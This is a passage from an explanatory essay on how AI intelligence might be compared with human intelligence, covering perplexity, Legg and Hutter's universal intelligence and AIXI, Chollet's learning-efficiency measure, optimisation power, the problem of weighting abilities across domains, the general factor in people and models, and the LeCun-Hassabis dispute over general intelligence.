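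If the same held for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that it may not, because his models come from a period when developers were free to improve both pretraining and everything else. Under a cap, developers would move people and chips to whatever was still allowed, so his figure could easily be too low.

Kaplan's Sonnet models show the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points higher at nearly the same loss, a rate of 15 points a year. That is about twice Ivanov's rate, but it comes from one company over a short period when reasoning models were new, and AECI may not match Epoch's index exactly.

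OpenAI's loss fell suddenly in 2026, but the capability indices did not rise as sharply. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a benchmark score also depends on whether a model that writes thousands of tokens benefits from them. If a model became much better at single predictions but gained less from long reasoning, its index score could rise less than the fall in its loss would suggest. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

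### Where people fall on the scale

People can do the same task. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an experiment in which people guessed a passage of English one letter at a time, guessing until they got each letter right. He recorded how many guesses each letter took. He then imagined that the guesser had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of guess counts, the twin could reconstruct the passage, so the list was a compressed version of it. A second copy of a language model unpacks a compressed file in the same way.

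Shannon calculated from how often his subjects needed each number of guesses that English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the reader has seen the previous hundred letters. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. His subjects therefore predicted text very well by the standard of any machine of the time.

His figures can't be plotted on OpenAI's chart, because his are for letters of English prose and OpenAI's are for tokens of code. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger, Lawrence Chan and Euan McLean compared people and language models directly by testing both on the same web text. In one experiment, people tried to name the next token. In another, they judged which of two candidates was more likely and by how much, and the researchers used these judgements to estimate a human perplexity. In both experiments, people did worse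 than the models, including fairly small versions of GPT-3.

By this measure, machines had passed people by 2022 at the latest. Yet METR puts the time horizon of GPT-3.5, which was stronger than those small models, at 30 seconds. A system could predict text better than people and still fail at most tasks that take a person a few minutes.

People are worse than language models at predicting the next token partly because they hardly ever practise. During pretraining, a language model only predicts the next token, over more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. People read for meaning and seldom need to predict whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". They are also bad at putting numbers on their uncertainty, which worsens their score on a perplexity test even when they understand the text.

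Averaging over tokens also matters because most tokens are routine and only a few depend on difficult reasoning. In a text of 1,000 tokens, for example, only ten might require it.

| Predictor | Probability given to each of the 990 routine tokens | Probability given to each of the 10 hard tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but shallow | 50% | 1% | 0.73 |
| Less fluent but able to reason | 40% | 90% | 0.91 |

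The first predictor wins by a wide margin, although it misses nearly every step that matters. It wins because it is slightly better at predicting spelling, layout and common phrases, and that small advantage is counted 990 times. A person with a mathematics degree reading a proof is probably more like the second predictor.

People solve hard problems by working on them for a while, trying something and going back when it fails. Current models also do their best thinking by reasoning step by step. A test of next-token prediction does not measure the benefit of either. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki has pointed out that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

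Prediction can still be informative beyond the human level, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can multiply 89 by 97 and write "the prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97" in a few seconds, but a predictor that has read only as far as "are" has to find the factors. If the numbers were hundreds of digits long, the author's multiplication would still be easy, but no person could find the factors. Scientific papers report the results of experiments that took years, and a perfect predictor would have to anticipate as much of each result as the preceding text made possible. A model trained on human writing can therefore predict better by becoming more capable than the writers, though such passages may be too rare to affect its average score much.

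Putting people on OpenAI's curve would require asking programmers to assign probabilities to thousands of tokens of the company's private code. OpenAI's engineers would have an unfair advantage because they wrote some of it, and other programmers would not know the company's coding habits. Judging by the 2022 experiment, both groups would probably score worse than GPT-3.5, so a limit of "no better than people" on this scale would rule out nearly every language model now in use.

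## Mathematical definitions of general intelligence

Benchmarks and text prediction both depend on material that somebody chose. A few researchers have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence mathematically, in terms that apply to any person, animal or machine. Such a definition might provide a unit for measuring intelligence, which test scores lack.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to define general intelligence mathematically. They compared dozens of existing definitions, concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and turned this idea into a formula.

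In their setup, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The rewards define the goal, so the same setup can represent a game, an exam or a job.

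The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule for producing observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
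- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so 3 bits give a weight of 1/8 and 5 bits give 1/32.
- Υ is the agent's score, the weighted sum.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

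This weighting gives specialized systems low scores. The chess computer Deep Blue would earn almost no reward outside chess, and chess is only one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that only remembers which actions earned rewards would score higher, since it could exploit patterns in many simple environments.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly. The infinite sum is manageable because the most complex environments contribute very little, but the complexity K is much harder to handle. Computing K requires finding the shortest program that produces a given result, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter don't think this makes the definition wrong. They point out that mathematicians have a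 good definition of a random sequence, even though no set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had earlier described the agent that maximises this score, which he called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with the weights above as initial probabilities. After each observation, it lowers the probability of environments that predicted badly. If a 3-bit environment and a 5-bit environment have both predicted everything perfectly so far, AIXI assigns the 3-bit one four times the probability of the other. It then works out which action would bring the most future reward, averaged over the remaining environments.

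AIXI can't be built because it also depends on K. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use it as the upper end of a continuum of intelligence, with AGI and superintelligence at lower points. Ever better systems could approach AIXI but never reach it. The group describes its use of the score as "not literal" and gives no number for people or for any AI system, so the continuum places people below AIXI but doesn't show how far below. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more compute, though the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

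AIXI also starts out knowing nothing about our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI because, unlike ordinary driving software, it would start with no knowledge of roads. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has processed the same training data. A fair comparison with an adult would require giving AIXI a lifetime of human experience.

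Under this definition, an AI exceeds a person if its weighted total is higher. It could score higher while being worse at most things people care about, since those are a small part of all computable environments.

The size of an AI's lead in Legg-Hutter intelligence would be hard to interpret. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give the maximum reward and others give none, whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. Even AIXI, which has the highest possible score, then scores less than twice as much as a random agent, though few people would call it less than twice as intelligent. Measuring from the lowest possible score wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent with that score skilfully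 avoids rewards, which takes as much intelligence as collecting them.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a particular theoretical computer, the reference machine. The choice of machine can change which environment counts as simpler. For example, if there are only two environments, one machine might give them complexities of 3 and 5 bits while another gives them 5 and 3.

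| Agent | Reward in the first environment | Reward in the second | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

On the first machine, B earns half of 1/8 plus all of 1/32, which is less than A's 1/8. On the second machine, B scores far higher than A, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

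Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes complexities by a limited number of bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a predictor based on these weights makes only a limited number of extra mistakes if it starts with a different machine. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 100-bit translator could change the relative weight of two environments by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

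An agent that acts may also never discover that its starting assumptions were wrong. Leike and Hutter demonstrate this by choosing an arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing, and designing a reference machine around it. The machine assigns most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI based on this machine will keep following the policy as long as it expects slightly more than zero reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that its rewards would have continued if it had.

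Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI based on one machine can score almost as badly as possible when scored using another. They also prove that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that AIXI is only a "relative theory of intelligence".

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For every agent, there is an environment that rewards what it does at some moment and punishes anything else. A definition of superiority that drops the weights and requires this kind of dominance therefore can't rank an AI above a person, or even above a thermostat.

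Defenders reply that the damaging machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter anticipated the problem in 2007 and suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents, which do well in many environments. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translators doesn't solve this, because someone must still choose which machine they translate to. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice and suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

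The defenders' reply is fairly convincing for very large gaps. If an AI beat people in nearly all simple environments, only a strange machine would rank people higher. But for agents with different strengths, like A and B, the choice of machine can decide the ranking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection to the weights. It supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Weighting real fields such as medicine and law by their importance to people would avoid Occam's razor, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

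### Twenty people and a simple algorithm

Legg and Hutter wrote, without measuring anyone, that people should do well in extremely simple environments, but that human brains are quite specialised and might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on turning the definition into a practical test.

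In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave 20 students and staff from a university department a simplified test based on similar ideas. Participants moved between coloured squares on a screen while two symbols, Good and Evil, left rewards and penalties behind them. Both symbols followed the same repeating pattern of moves, and nobody told the participants which was which. The test had seven environments, with three to nine squares each and 350 moves in all.

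The researchers compared 20 people with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. On a scale where random play averages 0 and the maximum is 1, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample of people was small, and the researchers had given the algorithm some advantage by trying 400 combinations of settings to tune it.

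Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test did not capture the real difference in intelligence, which is more sensible than taking the result to mean that a very simple program had reached the level of university researchers by 2011. People could make little use of what they knew about the world because the designers had deliberately removed anything familiar. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the test was probably not general enough, and that a better approximation might give people a clear lead. Until someone builds one, there is no good estimate of where people sit on the continuum that ends with AIXI.

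### Learning efficiency

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results, so even an impossibly large table of prepared answers would count as intelligent if it earned rewards in enough environments. François Chollet, who was a researcher at Google when he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), thinks this confuses intelligence with skill. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn, whereas a program may owe its skill to its programmers. Chollet argues in the paper that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

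He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Priors are the share of the shortest solution that the system already contained before training. Experience is the amount of relevant information that it then received and had not already absorbed. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that was missing both from the system at the start and from the simplest program that handles the training examples.

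Suppose two systems learn the same task, and the value is 1 for both.

| System | Final skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The fast learner scores 14 times as high, although the knowledgeable system is better at the task. If the task were diagnosing patients, a hospital would choose the knowledgeable system. Chollet accepts that a system that starts out able to do a task will score poorly on it, because he wants to measure how well a system handles situations its makers did not prepare it for.

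By this definition, an AI exceeds a person if it reaches the same skill at unfamiliar tasks from less information. A model could do every existing job better than any person and still not meet this standard, if it needed vastly more training than a person does. The definition is therefore a poor guide to what an AI can do today, but it may be a good guide to how it will handle problems nobody has seen before. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, is favorable to the definition but questions whether everything we mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency.

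Chollet's formula uses the same kind of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can compute it exactly either. Someone must also choose the tasks and their values, a choice he calls subjective. As a practical substitute, he created ARC, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The puzzles avoid language and school subjects, and assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

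People find these puzzles easy, but the best entry in the 2025 competition for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, solved only 24% of a private set, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). That figure is too old to describe current models. The same paper suggests that ARC may mainly measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Accuracy also doesn't measure the efficiency that Chollet cares about. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

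Many people have solved ARC puzzles, but calculating their intelligence as Chollet defines it would require knowing how much of each solution was already in their brains, not just their accuracy.

### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure based only on results. He ranks all the possible outcomes of a problem by the agent's own preferences and finds the share, p, that are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. The agent's optimisation power is −log₂ p bits. For example, if one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good, the agent's optimisation power is 19.9 bits.

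For example, suppose a factory has to run ten jobs on one machine, and some orders finish sooner than others. There are 3,628,800 possible orders. If a human planner picks an order, and about 3,500 orders including that one are at least as good, the planner's share is roughly one in a thousand, or 10 bits. If a program finds the single best order, its share is one in 3,628,800, or 21.8 bits.

The program seems more than twice as powerful, but this depends on counting every order as a separate outcome. The factory may care only about the finishing time. There might be 60 possible finishing times, with the program achieving the earliest and the planner the second earliest.

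| What counts as an outcome | Planner | Program |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the jobs | 10 bits | 21.8 bits |
| The finishing time | 4.9 bits | 5.9 bits |

The program's lead shrinks from nearly 12 bits to one. The program stays ahead under both counts because the better an outcome is, the fewer outcomes match or beat it. The counting method affects only the size of the gap on a single problem with agreed preferences, whereas changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking by universal intelligence.

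*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, compares outcomes with an explicit default distribution, such as the outcomes expected if the agent did nothing. *How to measure optimisation power* argues that the usual explanation, that a one-in-a-million result would take a million random tries, does not define a random try.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts the agent needed and mostly reflects the size of the problem. A computer that tried all 3,628,800 orders would get the full 21.8 bits. Another reader pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits in any one domain. His definition includes both the resources used to find a solution and the range of problems, but he gave no formula for combining them.

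An AI exceeds a person at a particular problem if it achieves more bits. Anyone could measure a person this way on a puzzle as small as the factory's, but Yudkowsky conceded that exact values can't be obtained for most real problems, and he gave no figure for a person. Small puzzles also limit what the measure can show, because nobody can achieve more than 21.8 bits by ordering ten jobs, however intelligent they are.

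## Whether abilities in different domains can be put on one scale

Scores for universal intelligence depend on an arbitrary choice of weights, and ordinary comparisons between AI and people have a similar problem. To call an AI far more intelligent than people overall, someone has to combine its results in mathematics, vision, law and many other fields, and there may be no correct way to do that. The objection goes as follows:

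1. People and machines have many abilities, not one.
2. An AI can be ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others.
3. Combining the results into one score requires a weight for each ability.
4. No set of weights is the correct one.
5. So "far more intelligent overall" has no fixed meaning.

Suppose people score 50 in each of two domains, while an AI scores 90 in the first and 40 in the second.

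| Way of combining the scores | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50 | 65 |
| Second domain counts for four fifths | 50 | 50 |
| Second domain counts for nine tenths | 50 | 45 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 55 |
| Weaker score only | 50 | 40 |

With a weighted average, the AI leads as long as the second domain counts for less than 80%. The objection's conclusion is therefore a little too strong, because people who disagree about the exact weights may all put the second domain below 80% and so agree about who is ahead. They would still disagree about the size of the lead. Equal weights put the AI 15 points ahead, but a weight of 75% on the second domain puts it only 2.5 points ahead. If the AI improved to 99 and 48, it would lead unless the second domain counted for more than 96%.

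The last two rows of the table reflect a different disagreement, about whether strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Using a weighted average assumes that it does. The harmonic mean, here 2 / (1/90 + 1/40), penalises a low score more heavily, and the last row uses only the weaker score. Averages are unsuitable for some jobs, such as surgery, where superb judgement does not make up for shaky hands.

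### Uneven profiles

Researchers divide ability in different ways. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They call the list a starting point and think AI systems probably have some cognitive processes that people lack. The objection requires only two domains in which people and AI rank differently, so the exact number of faculties hardly matters to it.

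*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. Knowledge of facts and meanings, language, and social cognition were among the strongest. Planning actions and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest. The systems had roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses and differed mainly in their overall level.

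A profile like this is weaker evidence of unevenness than it looks. If a system scores 90 in language and 40 in planning, the language test may have been easier, so calling its planning weaker assumes that the two scores share a scale. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people the same tests and reporting where the AI does better or worse than they do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) does this in a chart that shows AI ahead of doctors at diagnosing published cases and people ahead of robots at household tasks. It warns that scores are comparable only within each benchmark. Several of the AI scores are one to three years old, so AI may since have overtaken people on some of the tests where people led.

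AI abilities can also be uneven within a single task. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of statistical analyses and found that they mostly identified different problems. The AI reviewers could check whether an analyst had calculated a curve correctly, but not whether the analyst had interpreted a flat curve sensibly. They noticed missing comparisons with other models, but did not notice that a whole class of models was wrong for the scientific question. Even a score for "peer review" therefore combines several abilities, and someone has to decide how much each kind of problem counts.

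### Why equal weights are not neutral

Many benchmarks weight subjects in ways that nobody chose deliberately. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MMLU, which has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. In a simple average over all questions, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason to think law is the better indicator of general intelligence.

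Averaging by subject would give law and chemistry equal weight, but the result would still depend on the difficulty of each test. Suppose the first domain's test in the earlier example has 100 questions, and people get 50 right while the AI gets 90. If the designers add 400 easy questions that everyone answers correctly, people score 90% and the AI 98%. With equal weights, people now average 70% and the AI 69%, so the AI has fallen behind even though it made no new mistakes.

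One way to compare an AI's leads in different domains is to measure each against the spread of people's scores. Suppose an AI scores 40 points above the human average in one domain and 10 points below it in another. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 20 in the first domain and 5 in the second, the AI is two standard deviations ahead in one and two behind in the other, so the gaps are equal. But the result depends on which people are sampled. A sample with the same average but half the spread in the first domain would double the AI's lead there to four standard deviations.

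A single score also discards information. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that an average can make different situations look the same, so evaluators need to keep whatever detail later decisions require. An AI that scores 90 on one ability and 40 on another has the same average as one that scores 65 on both, but a customer who mainly needs the second ability should buy the AI that scores 65.

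### The general factor in people and in models

The weights would matter much less if abilities rose and fell together, as they do to some extent in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Statisticians can calculate such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much the test takers differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically captures 40% to 60% of the variance in people. Different sets of tests also give nearly the same factor, with correlations above 0.95.

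Researchers have since looked for a general factor in language models, treating each model as a test taker. At first there were too few capable models for this, as *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) noted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between benchmarks in a study of 29 models. The average was 0.73 in a larger study by Ilić and Gignac, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single dominant factor. The studies used somewhat different statistical methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

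| Test takers | Tests | Variance captured by the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| People, in many studies | Various | 40–60% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| 156 models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| The same 19, adjusted for release date | 5 benchmarks | 77% |

The factor looks stronger in models than in people, but models are an unusual population. Krakauer notes that companies design each model to improve on its predecessors, so later models are better than early ones at everything. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies train them with the same benchmarks in mind. Adjusting for release date removes only the first of these influences. Ilić and Gignac themselves thought the scores were better evidence of achievement than of intelligence.

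The general factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the change, and the data stop in December 2025.

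Still, these correlations are a good answer to the objection when we compare two language models. If one model scores higher than another on nearly every benchmark, almost any weighting of the benchmarks will rank that model higher.

Krakauer's calculation gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights. These weights best describe how models differ, but they don't measure how important each ability is. All five benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or programming, so a benchmark of household robotics might get a very different weight, or show that a second factor is needed.

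### One factor in each of two populations

A general factor found within each of two groups doesn't provide a scale for comparing them. Imagine three people and three models with these scores:

| Test taker | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 40 | 40 |
| Person B | 50 | 50 |
| Person C | 60 | 60 |
| Model A | 80 | 30 |
| Model B | 90 | 40 |
| Model C | 100 | 50 |

Among the people, a single factor explains all the variance in both scores, and the same is true among the models. Yet Person B and Model B have the same scores as in the original example, so which of them is ahead still depends on how the domains are weighted. Across all six, the correlation between the two domains is slightly negative. The example is plausible, since people and models also had trouble with different kinds of question in *Humanity's First Exam*.

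Psychologists have a name for the condition that these scores violate. A test has measurement invariance if test takers with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues call this necessary for valid comparisons between populations. They describe each score with the formula

score = starting level + loading × ability + noise,

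where the loading is how much the score rises with ability. If we take the second domain's score as the measure of ability, a person's score in the first domain equals their ability, while a model's equals its ability plus 50. The loadings match but the starting levels don't, so equal scores in the first domain would not indicate equal ability.

Researchers have tested for invariance between people and models mostly on personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes one such test, in which three language models tended to agree with a statement and also with its opposite. Their answers also lacked the five-trait structure that psychologists find in people's answers. Ability tests may come closer to invariance, since a tendency to agree doesn't help with solving algebra problems, but this shouldn't be assumed.

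A common scale would be easier to defend if g were a real capacity that caused people to do well on many tests, and if models had the same one. Some psychologists have identified g with processing speed or a particular brain network. Others think tests correlate because each one draws on many overlapping abilities, in which case g only summarises the scores. For models, Sühr and colleagues suggest the common factor could simply reflect model size and the amount of training data.

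### Better in every domain

If an AI scores 90 in mathematics and 55 in vision, and people score 50 in both, the AI ranks higher however the two domains are weighted. This is dominance, which means being at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. It is the best answer to the objection that abilities in different domains can't be put on one scale, because it lets us rank the AI above people without comparing mathematics with vision.

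Dominance shows much less about the size of the gap. In this example, the AI leads by 40 points if only the first domain counts, by 5 if only the second does, and by something in between under other weights. Even that range assumes that a point on one test is equivalent to a point on the other. If the scores support only rankings, dominance shows that the AI is ahead but not by how much.

Burnell and colleagues suggest a practical version, which is to give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then work out what percentage of the sample each system beats in each of the ten faculties. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample in any faculty. Beating the best person in each faculty would be a stronger result, but it is hard to estimate the margin of error on a maximum score.

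Percentiles put different abilities on a common scale, since a 99th-percentile score is equally rare in memory and in reasoning. But the scale ends at the best person in the sample. A system slightly better than everyone gets the same percentile as one that is vastly better, so percentiles can't measure the gaps that forecasts of superintelligence describe.

Dominance also depends on how finely someone divides up ability. The AI's 55 in the second domain might be the average of 80 for reading charts and 30 for counting objects. If people score 50 at each, the AI dominates them on a list of two domains but not on a list of three. On a list of thousands of narrow tasks, almost any system will lose on at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Definitions of superintelligence avoid this problem by requiring superiority in "virtually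 all" domains, but someone then has to decide which exceptions are unimportant, which amounts to choosing weights.

### Individuals and mixtures of people

An AI can beat every person individually and still lose to people who work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which presents an economic model from Google DeepMind, illustrates this with hypothetical coders and writers. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skill at each task. A coder or a writer working alone scores 1.8, but a coder and a writer together average 5 at each task and score 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks would score 3, so it would beat either of them alone but lose to the pair.

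Imas and colleagues define the convex hull of human capabilities as the set of all average profiles that people can form. On a graph of coding against writing, the coder and the writer are two points, and their possible mixtures lie on the line between them. An AI inside the hull is "minimal AGI". An AI is "supercompetent" if it beats every person in every productive skill, which in this example means scoring above 9 at both. It is "superintelligent" if it dominates the whole hull.

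Supercompetence and superintelligence are close. An average can't exceed its highest member, so an AI that beats every individual in every skill also beats every mixture of them in every skill. The two differ because the hull also includes coordination, the ability to work productively with others, which a supercompetent AI may lack. There is a much larger gap between beating each person's overall score, as the AI with 3 and 3 does, and beating the best coder at coding and the best writer at writing.

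Averaging the pair's skills is also a modelling choice. The pair could instead give coding questions to the coder and writing questions to the writer, and perform at 9 on both. An AI with 6 in each skill would beat the pair's averages but do worse than the pair would by dividing the questions this way.

The model also shows how a list of domains can omit a valuable ability. Some of its workers are coordinators, who have a skill of 1 at each task, so any test of individuals would rank them last. But adding two coordinators to twelve specialists raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0, because better coordination makes everyone in a firm more productive. The numbers are illustrative, but many people will have worked with someone like this.

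### Weighting by money or by human time

Abilities in different domains can be weighted by money, since employers already put prices on different kinds of work. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "economically valuable" work. Fletcher and Khan describe a more specific proposal from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it passed for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

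Prices are reasonable weights for predicting AI's effect on the economy, but they are too unstable to measure intelligence well. In the model by Imas and colleagues, coders earn 1.49 each when they are the only workers. When writers join them, coders earn 4.13, though their skill at coding hasn't changed. AI can also reverse the order of prices. Specialists earn more than coordinators before AI arrives (4.15 against 2.41) but less once AI is supercompetent (0.39 against 0.48).

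An AI's success can therefore reduce its score. If employers spend equal amounts on the two domains in the original example, the AI leads by 65 to 50. If it then makes work in the first domain so cheap that only a tenth of spending goes there, it trails by 45 to 50, even though its abilities haven't changed. Weighting by price also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

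Human effort is a more stable measure. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that current comparisons between AI and people "lack commensurability" and proposes scales based on how people perform, such as the hours a software engineer needs to solve a problem. An hour is the same unit in law as in programming, so an evaluator could weight each task by the time people need to do it. But this gives more weight to whatever people do slowly. Multiplying two very long numbers by hand might take an hour, while recognising a friend takes less than a second, so the multiplication would count thousands of times as much, and a pocket calculator would score well.

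Whoever chooses the weights may have a stake in the result. Fletcher and Khan call AI companies' definitions of AGI political instruments that influence what observers measure. Leaked documents reportedly show that Microsoft and OpenAI tied their contractual definition of AGI to $100 billion in profits, and Fletcher and Khan warn that such a threshold may reward delay. A company could give more weight to its model's strongest domains to attract investors, or to its weakest domains to stay under a legal limit on capability. Publishing the separate scores and the range of weights for which the AI leads would make both harder.

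### The case against general intelligence

A more radical view is that general intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the concept on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He says people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

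In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author (2026) argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see. They think we overlook our other limitations because we rarely attempt tasks that we can't do at all, such as finding our way by echolocation. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people. If they are right, a list of human faculties already gives extra weight to the things people do well.

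Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the human brain and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers that can carry out any computation), and that with enough time, memory and data they could in principle learn anything computable. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess and built modern science and airliners than that they play chess imperfectly. Elon Musk agreed with him.

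Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, its time, memory and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Hassabis is right that people can learn far more than evolution prepared them for, and LeCun's side is right that people learn some things much less well than others. Neither point helps much in measuring the gap between AI and people. People and AI models both qualify as general by Hassabis's criterion, so it can't show how far one is ahead of the other.

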